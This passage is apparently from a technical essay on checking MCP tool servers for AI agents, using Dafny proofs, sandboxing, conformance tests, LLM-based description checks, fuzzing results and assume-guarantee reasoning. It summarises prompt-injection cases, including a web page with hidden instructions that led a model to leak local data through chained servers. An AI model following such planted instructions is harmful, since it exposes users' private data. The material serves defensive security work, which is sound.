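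*The Cecil Language*, the specification of an earlier language by Craig Chambers, one of EML's designers, instead has programmers settle a conflict between two independent modules by writing a *resolving module* that extends both. When a programmer combines the modules, a simple check confirms that the necessary resolving modules are present. A resolving module for LocalFiles and CloudDrive would contain the two problem cases, `transfer(Local, Cloud)` and `transfer(Cloud, Local)`. The data company could write this module and include the fast copy in it. The drawback is that many pairs of modules might need resolving. Ten independent storage modules make 45 pairs, although one resolving module can deal with several. According to the specification, the exact meaning of Cecil's modules was still being developed.

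A third option is to let developers write whatever cases they like and check the combination at the end. Panizzi and Pastorelli's *Multimethods and separate static typechecking in a language with C++-like object model* describes OOLANG, a language that works this way. When OOLANG compiles a module, it reports an error if a call has no visible applicable code, but usually only a warning for a tie, since another module may contain the case that settles it. The final check runs when the modules are linked. It reads the kinds and the headers of the cases from the compiled files, so it needs no source code. OOLANG does most of this work anyway to build the table it uses to find the right code for each call.

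A client could run a similar check when it connects, provided that each server declared its kinds and cases:

```
for each operation
    for each combination of concrete kinds its arguments allow
        list the declared cases that apply
        none                                  -> report a gap
        none more specific than all the rest  -> report a tie
```

With *k* kinds and *n* arguments there are at most kⁿ combinations, so `transfer`, which takes two arguments, has at most 100 with ten kinds of storage. Checking them takes little computation, but the problems appear late, and the person who finds them may be unable to fix either module.

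| Approach | Can any team add a kind? | Can a third party add a case for two other teams' kinds? | When does a problem surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EML's three rules | yes | no | when a team checks its own module |
| Closed set of kinds | no | no | when a team checks its own module |
| Resolving modules | yes | yes | when someone combines the modules |
| Check of the assembled list | yes | yes | when the client connects |

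Some designs fall in between. Panizzi and Pastorelli describe three versions of the type system for Dubious, a small experimental language that preceded EML. The strictest allowed fully modular checking, while the others relaxed some limits but required simple checks at link time. MultiJava, an extension of Java based on that work, needs no link-time check. It always treats the object on which a program calls a method as the owner, so programmers don't have to choose an owner position.

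A tie-breaking rule looks easier than any of these fixes, but it could hide a real disagreement between two teams about whose code should run. Panizzi and Pastorelli mention another design for Java, parasitic multimethods, that gives one argument priority and settles remaining conflicts by the order of the program text. If the source had priority, LocalFiles's code would run for the copy from disk to drive, but the copy from drive to disk would still have no code.

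For an organisation that assembles an agent, the best choice is probably to combine the three rules with a check of the assembled list. It can require the rules in modules that it writes or commissions, but it also needs the check because it can't impose the rules on outside publishers.

### Applying this to real tool lists

The research on EML, Cecil and OOLANG is about programming languages, and it applies here only by analogy, with servers treated as modules and storage items as kinds. One important difference is that EML has a built-in mechanism that chooses the case from a call's arguments, whereas an MCP client calls a named tool on a particular server. LocalFiles and CloudDrive would each offer their own `transfer`, and the language model would choose between them by reading their descriptions. The organisation would have to add a *dispatcher*, ordinary code that offers the model a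 single `transfer` and forwards each call according to the kinds of source and destination. Because MCP connects servers to a client and not to each other, the dispatcher would also have to carry the content from one server to the other.

Clashing names are the most visible problem without a dispatcher. EML avoids them by including the module in every operation's full name. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on how tools from different sources can interfere with each other, reports on nearly 1,500 MCP servers from public registries and lists name collisions first among the common issues. Microsoft Research also notes that language model providers' APIs reject duplicate names, so a duplicate can stop the agent from working at all.

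The worse outcome is a call that goes to the wrong server. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user had connected servers for GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, both of which offered `get_file_contents`. Calls meant for Obsidian went to GitHub's tool, which returned an error because the `owner` argument was missing. If the two tools' schemas had matched, the wrong tool would have run without an argument error, which could do real damage if the operation writes or deletes data. A reply in another thread on the forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, confirmed that at least one other user's commands were going to the wrong servers. It suggested running one server at a time or giving the servers less similar names.

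The usual fix for colliding tool names is to prefix each tool's name with its server's name. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) announced an optional prefix for each server in its agent framework. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar change to OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The prefix should come from the client's settings, not from the name a server reports for itself.

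Prefixes work well when two operations share a name by accident, as a web search and a mailbox search might. They don't help when two servers implement the same operation for different arguments. Renaming the two versions of `transfer` to `local_transfer` and `drive_transfer` removes the duplicate name, but there may still be no code to copy from the drive to the disk. The person assembling the agent therefore has to identify the kind of clash before choosing a fix.

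The list can also change while the agent is working, because a user may connect a new server halfway through a conversation. If every module follows the three rules, the new one needs only its own check and can't create a gap or a tie among the existing modules. If the organisation instead checks the assembled list, the client must repeat the check before the model sees any of the new tools, since one more case can turn a working pair into a tie. Since the July version of the standard, a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a check made on one connection won't be undermined by a different list on the next.

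A call can fail because of timing even when every case exists. In one EML example, a module passes the check, but a call fails because it runs before the line that adds the operation's case. Millstein and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, loading all the declarations before running anything else. A client can do the same by collecting the lists from all its servers before it offers the model any tools. A service that runs several copies of its server has a similar problem during an upgrade. The new version of MCP allows any request to go to any copy, according to its release post, so a client could get its list from a new copy and then have its call go to an old one that doesn't have the operation yet.

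An operation that a server advertises but never implemented is the hardest for a check of the list to catch, because a client can't tell a working tool from an empty one until it makes a call. MCP Interviewer, a program from Microsoft Research, can use a language model to write a test plan and then call each of a server's tools to see whether it behaves as expected. This should catch tools that do nothing. Testing `send` means sending a real message, though, so such tests belong in an account set up for the purpose. One successful call also covers only one combination of kinds, so `transfer` needs at least four calls. Even four successful copies don't show whether the code handles an empty file, a full disk or a name that already exists. To find that out, someone has to check each module's code against its interface.

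## Checking one module's code against its interface

Once a call to `transfer` reaches LocalFiles, the user depends on that module's code to satisfy the contract. A proof gives the most confidence that it will. Confining the module, testing it, and having a language model compare its code with its description all give less confidence, but they take less work or apply to code that nobody could realistically prove correct.

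### Proving the code correct

Dafny is a programming language in which contracts are part of the program. Before the program runs, Dafny's verifier tries to prove that each method meets its contract for every possible input. A method must make its postcondition true, and it may change only the outside variables that its contract lists. The documentation for Sireum, another verification system, sets out the same rule about variables.

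Here is a much reduced `transfer` in simplified Dafny, in which the only remaining failure is a name clash. `S` and `D` are the source and destination folders, each a map from names to contents, and `n` is the name of the file to copy.

```
method Transfer(n: Name) returns (r: Result)
  requires n in S
  modifies D
  ensures  (r == Ok && n !in old(D) && D == old(D)[n := S[n]])
        || (r == NameTaken && n in old(D) && D == old(D))
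{
  if n in D {
    r := NameTaken;
  } else {
    D := D[n := S[n]];
    r := Ok;
  }
}
```

The verifier turns the method into a formula called the *verification condition*. If the formula is true for all values of its variables, the code meets the contract. To build it, the verifier works backwards from the postcondition Q and computes the *weakest precondition* (wp) of each statement, meaning the least that must be true before the statement for Q to be true after it. This method needs only three rules:

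wp(x := e, Q) = Q with e in place of x

wp(A; B, Q) = wp(A, wp(B, Q))

wp(if b then A else B, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(A, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(B, Q))

Write D₀ for the destination before the call and D[n ↦ c] for D with content c stored under the name n. The postcondition is then:

Q = [r = Ok ∧ n ∉ D₀ ∧ D = D₀[n ↦ S(n)]] ∨ [r = NameTaken ∧ n ∈ D₀ ∧ D = D₀]

If the name is taken, the code only sets r to NameTaken. Putting that value into Q makes the left half false and leaves:

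n ∈ D₀ ∧ D = D₀

If the name is free, the last statement sets r to Ok, which leaves n ∉ D₀ ∧ D = D₀[n ↦ S(n)]. Stepping back over the assignment to D gives:

n ∉ D₀ ∧ D[n ↦ S(n)] = D₀[n ↦ S(n)]

D equals D₀ when the method starts, so the rule for `if` produces this verification condition:

n ∈ S ⇒ [(n ∈ D₀ ⇒ n ∈ D₀ ∧ D₀ = D₀) ∧ (n ∉ D₀ ⇒ n ∉ D₀ ∧ D₀[n ↦ S(n)] = D₀[n ↦ S(n)])]

Both inner parts are true whatever the folders contain, because each conclusion only repeats its premise and adds that something equals itself. S(n) has a value only if the file exists, so Dafny also requires a proof of n ∈ S where the code reads the file, which the precondition provides. The source stays unchanged because the verifier rejects any assignment to `S`, which isn't in the `modifies` clause.

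Suppose the developer forgets the `if` and always writes the file. The verification condition becomes n ∈ S ⇒ n ∉ D₀, which is false when both folders contain a `report.txt`. The verifier therefore rejects the method, which would have overwritten the existing file.

Real code copies a large file in blocks, and loops take more effort. Dafny discards most of what it knew about a variable that a loop changes, so the developer has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass:

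```
while k < |source|
  invariant k <= |source| && copy == source[..k]
```

The invariant is true at the start, when k is 0 and the copy is empty. Each pass appends block k and adds 1 to k, so the invariant stays true. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the source, so the copy is the whole file. If the disk fills up halfway, however, the destination holds half a file. The contract requires that nothing has changed after `NoSpace`, so the proof fails until the developer adds code to delete the fragment. An ordinary test would probably miss this bug unless someone thought to fill the disk.

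Dafny generates the verification condition and passes it to Z3, an automatic theorem prover, so the work left to people is mostly writing contracts and invariants. Language models can now draft these too, and *VERDICT* (2026) uses them to do so for several functions at once. Programming language is another obstacle, because most MCP servers are written in Python or JavaScript. A team can write the sensitive part in Dafny and compile it to either language, but few will rewrite a whole server.

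An organisation that receives a proof from a publisher should run the verifier itself. Dafny lets a programmer assume a statement without proving it, or declare that some code lives outside the program, and either shortcut can let the programmer skip the difficult part of a proof. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for checking components that language models write. The checker bans both shortcuts, verifies the submission against a public contract within a 120-second time limit, treats warnings as errors, and compiles and runs exactly the source that it verified.

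A complete ban on external operations won't work for storage tools, because they have to write to a disk or call a drive's web service. The proof has to assume that each of these operations meets its contract. Many tools only pass a request to an existing web service, so nearly all their behaviour is covered by that assumption, and a proof about the few remaining lines is of little use.

The proof also assumes that nothing else changes `D` between the test for the name and the write, which isn't guaranteed on a real disk. The usual fix is to use an operating system call that creates a file only if the name is free, in one indivisible step. The separate test is then unnecessary, and the proof can rely on the call's contract.

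### Confining what the module can do

Suppose the LocalFiles team models names and contents but not sharing. A line of code that publishes a link to the new copy changes neither `S` nor `D`, so the proof succeeds even though the code violates the contract's effects clause. The team could extend the model, but it would have to think of every kind of effect.

Effect confinement avoids this by running the code where it can't cause other effects. A *capability* is a reference that identifies a resource and also carries permission to use it, such as an open file handle. A confined module can use only the capabilities that someone hands it. If LocalFiles receives one handle for reading the source and another for creating a single item in the destination, it can't open any other file or contact the network, whatever its code contains. In the notation that Shi and colleagues use for effects, the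 aim is:

Ψ_act ⊆ Ψ_granted ⊆ Ψ_claim

The surroundings enforce the left-hand relation on every run. Someone has to check the right-hand relation, but they can do this by comparing two short lists, without reading the module's code.

A programming language can enforce confinement if its modules reach files and networks only through what they import or receive as arguments. Putting capabilities into the types also suits code that the agent writes. Python and JavaScript don't work this way in ordinary use, because any module can import the standard file and network libraries. Servers written in those languages need an operating-system sandbox, which blocks a process from everything outside a fixed list of allowed resources. Each local MCP server is already a separate process, so each can have its own list.

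*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) shows why this checking is worthwhile. The researchers sent many hostile arguments to MCP servers, and four servers affected the test machine itself. One deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path out of its notes folder, a third closed terminal sessions that it hadn't opened, and a fourth started new processes without limit. They ran the tests in a sandbox with a read-only view of the disk and a private folder for temporary files.

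It is difficult to make the list narrow enough. CloudDrive must contact its drive service to upload a document, and it would contact the same address to create a public link. A sandbox that filters by network address has to allow both or neither. If the drive service issues access tokens that permit creating items but not sharing them, the organisation can use these to allow uploads but block public links. Otherwise, it can route the traffic through a small program that forwards only upload requests.

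*Governed MCP* (2026) instead proposes checking tool calls at a gateway, which can examine all of them because they pass through the same protocol method. The gateway can block a call or inspect a result, but it can't monitor what the server does in between. The weather tool that reports each query to an analytics service would therefore look normal.

Confinement also doesn't establish that a module does its job. A LocalFiles that fills every copy with zeros uses exactly the permitted handles.

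### Testing the module from outside

A test can find the zeros with a single call. It doesn't require a proof or access to the source, but it covers only the input it uses.

MCP's maintainers publish a conformance suite. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025), the suite tests a server by connecting to it as a client, sending requests and checking the responses. To test a client, it starts its own server and records what the client sends. The server scenarios include the opening handshake, tool listing and various kinds of tool call.

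The suite is mainly for grading software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build servers and clients. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a 100% pass rate for the top tier and 80% for the second, with no minimum for the third. The percentage excludes tests for experimental features and tests that someone has successfully marked as disputed. An SDK can move down a tier if tests on its latest stable release fail continuously for four weeks.

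A high score may cover only half of a library. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit in which the PHP SDK passed 67 of 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, almost entirely because of authorisation failures. The low client score matters little to a developer using the SDK to build a server. A passing build is weaker evidence than a score, because the test suite accepts a list of known failures and reports an error only when the results differ from that list.

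To keep the suite up to date with the specification, the maintainers rely on a rule that Model Context Protocol has adopted. A proposal that changes observable protocol behaviour can't become final until someone adds a test scenario for it. It also needs a file that links each "must" and "should" in the text to a check or to a reason for not checking it. The stated motive is that two supposedly compliant SDKs sometimes turned out to behave differently. The rule exempts security advice about hardening an implementation, because nobody can tell from the messages whether a developer followed it.

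The suite tests whether a server follows the protocol. LocalFiles could delete every file it copies and still pass, because the protocol doesn't define what `transfer` means.

*Consumer-driven contract tests* can fill this gap. In ordinary web development, each team that uses a service writes down the requests it sends and the parts of the replies it relies on, and the provider runs all these examples before every release. An agent complicates the arrangement because its calls come from a language model, and nobody can list them in advance. The organisation that assembles the agent has to write the examples on the model's behalf, and the contract is the natural place to get them:

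```
copy an empty file                   -> ok; the copy is empty
copy onto a name already in use      -> NameTaken; both items unchanged
copy to a full disk                  -> NoSpace; no fragment remains
copy, then list who can open folder  -> the same people as before
copy from a disconnected drive       -> Unavailable; nothing has changed
```

Each line tests a clause that a simple successful copy would not test. A failing example also shows the publisher what a customer depends on.

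Testing more calls raises confidence only slowly. If 300 randomly chosen calls all succeed, the failure rate for calls of that kind is probably below 1%, because a module that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate doesn't apply to calls from an attacker, who doesn't choose arguments at random.

### Comparing the description with the code

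Most tools are described only by a paragraph of English, with no contract to prove or test. A language model can judge whether the code matches that paragraph. Shi and colleagues at Fudan University did this on a large scale.

They treat a tool as a pair T = (D, C) of description and code. Φ_claim is the functionality that the description promises and Φ_act is what the code provides, while Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the declared and actual effects. A tool has a *description-code inconsistency* (DCI) if:

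DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

The two halves differ for a good reason. A tool that does less than it promises will let the agent down, so the functions must be equal. A tool that declares an effect and doesn't cause it does no harm, so the actual effects need only be a subset. Shi and colleagues divide the inconsistencies into seven kinds, for which they found these real cases:

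| Kind | Formal condition | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | an "echo" tool adds a secret key to its reply |
| Overclaimed function | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | a trading tool promises to ask for approval, then submits the order directly |
| Misclaimed function | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ | a tool for weather forecasts looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | no single Φ_claim | "Process some data" |
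| Heavy use of resources | an undeclared effect costs more than a threshold | a tool that returns a document's text also saves intermediate files |
| Change of state | an undeclared effect alters the system | a tool that saves code also changes the file's permissions |
| Data leak | an undeclared effect sends sensitive data outside | a "local" PDF converter uploads the PDF |

DCIChecker works in two stages and never runs the tool. It first finds each tool in a server's Python source, including those whose description is only a comment at the top of a function. It then collects the code behind the tool, up to three calls deep: the entry function, the project's own helper functions, and any calls to sensitive libraries, such as those that use the network or read secret settings.

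In the second stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks the description against the code twice, once with a prompt asking whether they are consistent and once with a prompt asking whether they are inconsistent. If its answers differ, even just about the kind of inconsistency, it is given both explanations in a third prompt and decides between them. The wording makes a large difference. On 400 tools the researchers had labelled by hand, the model found 47.21% of the inconsistent tools with the "consistent?" prompt alone. With the "inconsistent?" prompt alone, it found all of them but was wrong about roughly one in five of the tools it flagged. The full procedure found 97.46%, and 96% of its flags were correct. It needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

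DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, but 2,170 of the tools had no description to compare with their code. It flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 as inconsistent, which is 11.20% of the tools it could check and 9.93% of all tools. At least one inconsistent tool appeared in 775 servers (35%), and 183 servers (about 8%) accounted for 60% of the cases. Overclaiming is the most common kind of inconsistency, at 35.4%, and mismatched functions of all kinds make up three quarters. This suggests that carelessness or optimism explains much of the problem, since an attacker gains more from hiding an effect than from promising a feature that doesn't exist.

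The reported 97.46% is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker catches, known as its *recall*, and it looks too high. The 400 labelled tools were not a random sample. Half came from tools that DCIChecker had judged inconsistent and half from those it had judged consistent. People found 8 false alarms in the first half and 5 missed inconsistencies in the second, so within the sample recall is 192 / (192 + 5), or 97.46%. But DCIChecker judged about eight times as many tools consistent as inconsistent, so each miss in the sample represents far more tools than each correct alarm does. Scaling both halves up to the full set gives:

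correct alarms = 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

misses = (17,030 − 1,907) × 5/200 = 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 378

recall ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

The miss rate is estimated from only five misses, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts recall between roughly 68% and 94%. Accounting for misses also raises the estimated share of inconsistent tools, among all those DCIChecker could check, from 11.2% to about 13%. The 96% precision needs no such correction because it concerns only the tools that DCIChecker flagged.

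The same sampling problem affects the comparison with other checkers. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, and the next-best checker, MCPDiff, found 90. But those 192 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them. A fairer test would start from tools that neither checker had selected.

People can examine the design of a proof checker or a sandbox for gaps, but DCIChecker's verdicts come from a language model, so its measured error rates are the main evidence of how far to trust it. If those rates are wrong, the guarantee is wrong too. Someone who relied on the 97% figure would expect about 48 missed tools in the whole collection, while the sample suggests nearly 400. At a miss rate of 2.5%, an agent with 40 approved tools has on average one whose description is wrong. The rates also apply only to one model with one set of prompts, and a publisher who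 can run the same checker can keep rewording a description until it passes.

False alarms vary even more between learned checkers. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, examined more than 19,000 MCP server repositories and concluded that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI identified were exploitable. Judging exploitability is a different and arguably harder task, since an attacker may be unable to reach a flaw in the code. Still, a team that adopts a learned checker should measure the checker's accuracy on the team's own modules, sampling tools that pass as well as those that fail.

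### The 253 bugs in 118 servers

ToFu, the program that Ananto and colleagues built, gives the language model a smaller part. The model reads a tool's description and schema and chooses suitable checks from a library of 74. For an argument that names a file in a workspace, for instance, it would choose the check that the tool stays inside that workspace. It also suggests starting inputs. A *fuzzer*, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs, then calls the tool for 60 seconds, and ordinary code decides whether anything went wrong. If the checks class an input x as invalid, written V(x), the tool should reject it. ToFu therefore looks for:

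V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x))

For Python servers, it also records which files, network addresses and commands the code actually uses, so it can catch a tool that reads a forbidden file but returns a harmless-looking answer.

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. Ananto and colleagues reproduced and reviewed them by hand, dismissed 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affect 343 tools in 118 of the 273 servers tested, or 43%. Those 273 came from an original list of 13,875 records and were the servers that could run without an account or outside service the researchers lacked, so the percentage may not apply to the rest.

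The contract for `transfer` gives a way of sorting the bugs by the clause that would forbid them:

| Kind of bug | Number | Clause that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output: the result repeats text from an argument without making it harmless | 115 | none so far; needs a postcondition on the result's text |
| Path traversal: a crafted path leads outside the permitted folder | 64 | effects |
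| Log injection: text from an argument can forge entries in a log | 58 | none so far; needs a postcondition on log entries |
| Server-side request forgery: the caller makes the tool contact a forbidden address | 7 | effects |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | effects |
| Command injection: text from an argument runs as a system command | 3 | effects |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | effects |

An effects clause like the one for `transfer` would therefore cover 80 of the 253, or about a third, including nearly all of the more alarming ones. Confinement could block most of these even if nobody found the bug. For example, a module that holds a handle to one folder can't follow a path out of it, although a sandbox that exposes the user's whole home directory would still let the module access other files there.

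No clause written so far would catch the other 173. A contract can rule them out, but only if someone thinks to add the clause. ToFu's library originally had no check for reflected output, and Ananto and colleagues added one only after a test run exposed the problem. That check accounts for 45% of the verified bugs. The harm from reflected output depends on what displays or reads the result, so treating all 253 as equally serious would overstate the danger.

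Whether a behaviour is a bug can depend on the tool's contract. One server offers a tool that runs AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac computers. A competing test program, VIPER-MCP, had the tool read the system's password file and counted this as a successful attack. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times and raised no alarm, because the tool's declared purpose is to run whatever script it receives, and doing so does not break its contract. An organisation that does not want this behaviour should refuse the tool or confine it.

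Fuzzing is partly random, so one clean run isn't strong evidence. Three runs with the same setup found 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Turning on all 74 checks for every tool wouldn't help much. It more than doubled the number of reports, but over 90% of the reports on tools that only this setting flagged were false.

### When only a remote endpoint is visible

Outsiders can't prove a remote server's running code correct, put it in a sandbox or show it to a language model, even if the company that runs the server publishes a repository. They can still test the server, but the tests will find less. In the first of ToFu's three runs, ignoring the records of files and addresses cut the number of candidate bugs from 436 to 373. Nearly all the loss was in Python servers, where the number fell from 169 to 107. The Python figures are probably the better guide to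 what an outside tester would miss, since ToFu had almost no such records for JavaScript servers. These counts were taken before human review, so the share of real bugs lost could differ.

As with Mail, the tester should use a separate account. The tester should also make the test calls look like ordinary ones, because a server designed to deceive could work correctly only when it detects a test.

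Some postconditions are easy to check on every real call. After copying a document to the drive, the client can read the new document back, compare it with the original, and list who can open it. Ideally it does this through the drive's own interface rather than CloudDrive, since a faulty module may report a bad copy as good. This check catches a missing document or an unwanted public link, but only after the copy has been made, and it adds at least one request to each copy.

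The client can also check that a tool's definition hasn't changed since someone approved it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's definition at approval and comparing it with the current definition's hash before every call. This check blocks the call if the description or schema has changed, but it doesn't detect changes to the code behind an unchanged definition.

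The organisation can limit CloudDrive's effects only by limiting the access and content it hands over. An access token that covers one drive folder keeps CloudDrive out of the others, even if its code is malicious. But no token controls what the operator does with content after receiving it, so it is safest to assume that the operator can read and keep everything the agent sends. If an outside company runs the CloudDrive server, copying a private file through it is itself a disclosure under the policy on private content. The organisation has to either name that company as a permitted recipient or block private files from going to the server.

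## Combining the separate checks into a claim about the whole

Even if LocalFiles, CloudDrive and Mail have each passed their own checks, the organisation can't claim that private content never reaches an outsider, because that depends on what the modules do together. The standard way to establish a claim about the whole system is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which means proving a component correct under an assumption about its surroundings, then proving that the surroundings satisfy that assumption.

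### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. M₁ ‖ M₂ stands for two components running together. The simplest rule is:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

In words, if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. Here "true" means that nothing is assumed, so M₂ has to ensure A regardless of what M₁ does.

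As a first example from the policy, let P be the claim that `transfer` never puts a private local file where an outsider can open it. M₁ is LocalFiles and M₂ is CloudDrive. LocalFiles uses two operations that core declares and CloudDrive implements: `readers`, which lists the people who can open a folder, and `create`, which adds an item to a folder.

```
transfer(source: Local, destination)
  if source is private and readers(destination) includes an outsider
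      return an error
  create(destination, name of source, content of source)
```

The assumption A has two parts:

- A1: `readers(folder)` omits nobody who can open the folder.
- A2: only people who can open the folder can open an item that `create` adds to it.

When a call tries to copy a private file, the code reaches `create` only if the test found no outsider on the list. In that case, no outsider can open the folder, by A1, and no outsider can open the new item, by A2. If the code never reaches `create`, it copies nothing. P holds in both cases, which proves the first premise. The CloudDrive team proves the second premise by checking its own code against A, which belongs in core's interface as part of the contracts for `readers` and `create`. Neither team needs the other's code. If a third storage module is added later and its team proves A, the LocalFiles proof covers that module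 too.

A1 doesn't require the list to be exact. A list with too many names makes LocalFiles refuse some harmless copies, but it can't break P. The least demanding assumption that still guarantees P is preferable, because more modules will satisfy it. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute this *weakest assumption* automatically for components with a finite number of states. Their algorithm marks the states in which P has failed, works backwards to the states from which the component's surroundings can no longer prevent the failure, and forbids the steps that lead there. They developed it for an aircraft that steers by camera. A storage tool has no fixed limit on its states, so someone would first have to write a simplified, finite model of it.

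### When each module relies on the other

Now suppose the LocalFiles team deletes its test because it expects CloudDrive to do the testing, while the CloudDrive team expects its callers to have done it. Consider two claims:

- L: LocalFiles hands over no private file for a folder that outsiders can open.
- C: CloudDrive accepts no private file for a folder that outsiders can open.

Both ⟨C, LocalFiles, L⟩ and ⟨L, CloudDrive, C⟩ are true, since handing a file over and accepting it are the same event. But the two proofs establish only that L and C are either both true or both false, so it would be a mistake to conclude that both are true. Here both are false, because neither module tests anything, and the first private file that the agent copies to a supplier's folder breaks both claims.

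One way out is to forbid circles, as the rule above does by giving M₂ an empty assumption. When two modules really do depend on each other, their teams can break the circle with time. Somewhere around it, a promise about the next event must rest only on earlier events:

if C is true of the first k − 1 handovers, L is true of the first k

if L is true of the first k handovers, C is true of the first k

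Both claims hold trivially before the first handover, so the two lines establish L and C for one handover, then for two, and so on. Without its test, LocalFiles fails the first line because it can hand over a private file even after 99 harmless ones. With the test, LocalFiles satisfies the first line, and CloudDrive satisfies the second without a test of its own.

Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule of this kind for communicating processes in 1981, and Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out a more general theory in 1993. Their theory requires each assumption to be a *safety property*, meaning that any failure occurs at a definite moment. This excludes assumptions that something will eventually happen. For example, if LocalFiles and CloudDrive each reply only after the other has, then each will reply provided the other does, but both wait forever.

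### Contracts that don't connect

A module can also meet its contract without guaranteeing what the next call requires. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small C list library. The first contract for adding an element guarantees only that the result is some list, while the contract for measuring a list requires its length to fit in an ordinary integer. A program that creates a list, adds two elements, removes one and asks for the length is clearly safe, but the contracts are too weak to prove it because they leave the length unspecified after the first addition. A stronger postcondition fixes this by stating that the result is the old list with the new element in front.

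In an ordinary program, the calling code shows which sequences of calls matter. A library that anyone may use has no such code, and neither does a set of agent tools, because the language model chooses the calls as it runs. ACCORD, a program by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to draft an *interface protocol*, which lists the permitted sequences and the facts that each call must establish for later calls. A proof checker then confirms that the contracts guarantee those facts. Such a protocol would include Mail's rule that the sent folder must be checked before a message is sent again.

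Li and colleagues proved 259 C functions free of memory errors this way, under stated assumptions. People still had to judge whether the formal statements matched the requirements, and this took an estimated 10 minutes to 8 hours for each of seven cases. In one case, a reviewer who looked into an odd restriction on the order of calls found a real out-of-bounds read, which the library's maintainers have since fixed.

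### Shared state

The proof about `transfer` has a gap. Consider this sequence:

1. LocalFiles calls `readers` on a drive folder and finds only staff.
2. A colleague shares the folder with a supplier.
3. LocalFiles calls `create`, and the supplier can open a private file.

CloudDrive satisfied A1 at step 1 and A2 at step 3, yet P is false. The proof used the list from step 1 as though it still described the folder at step 3.

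Part of the remedy is a *frame condition*, a clause that limits what an operation may change, like `modifies` in Dafny. The contract for `transfer` already has one, "changes nobody's access to anything". If every operation that shouldn't change access includes the same clause, none of them can cause step 2.

That leaves operations whose purpose is to change access, and people who use the drive's website without going through the agent at all. No clause in the agent's contracts binds those people. The condition therefore has to move into the operation that does the writing:

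```
create(folder, name, content, allowed)
  ensures   folder holds a new item with this name and content
            when the item appeared, everyone who could open folder
            was in allowed
  fails     AccessTooWide  only if someone outside allowed could open
                           folder; nothing has changed
```

LocalFiles passes the list of staff as `allowed`, and the drive service checks access and writes the item in one indivisible step. The call that creates a file only if its name is free works the same way. A service can get the same result with a version number. The `readers` call returns the current version of the folder's access settings, and `create` fails if that version has changed. If the drive supports neither method, the organisation can claim only that no outsider had access when LocalFiles checked.

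### Tools that leak only in combination

Information can leak even when no module makes hidden changes that affect another. Suppose core also has an operation `read(item)`, and ignore the label clauses for now. The agent reads a private salary file that the user is allowed to read, and `read` returns its content accurately. The agent then calls `send` to send a message containing the salaries to an outside address. Mail delivers the message unaltered to that address, so both calls meet their contracts even though the policy is broken.

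*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a very similar case with real servers, reported by the security firm Snyk. One MCP server fetched web pages and another converted files into plain text. An attacker's web page contained hidden instructions. The model followed them, read local data through the converter and sent it out through the server with network access. Each call was a valid use of its tool, so the theft was visible only in the whole sequence. A converter has to open files to do its job, although one that can open private files is arguably never entirely harmless.

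A second case that people cite fits less well, because one of the modules was also flawed on its own. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that an attacker who could influence the model could run code on the user's machine by combining Anthropic's server for Git, a version control system, with its server for files. But the Git server alone could delete files and read ones it was not supposed to access, and a thorough check of that module should have caught those flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic released fixes in December 2025, six months after Cyata reported the flaws, and removed one of the operations.

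*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) gives an idea of how much a server-by-server check would miss. The attack it studies needs three abilities: taking in outside content, reading private data and sending data over a network. Of 1,360 servers, 121 had a tool with the first ability, 149 the second and 89 the third. Only 2 had all three, so a reviewer checking servers individually would find the complete set only twice. But there are about 1.6 million ways to choose one server from each group, although not all of these combinations would work as an attack and few people would install most of them.

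### Why noninterference is not preserved

Computer security has a precise way to state that nothing leaks. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced *noninterference* in 1982: secret inputs do not affect public outputs. Let Out(l, h) be the set of public outputs that a system can produce from public inputs l and secret inputs h. Noninterference then requires:

Out(l, h) = Out(l, h′) for all l, h and h′

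The definition uses a set because a system may make random choices. Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that two modules with this property don't always form a system that has it.

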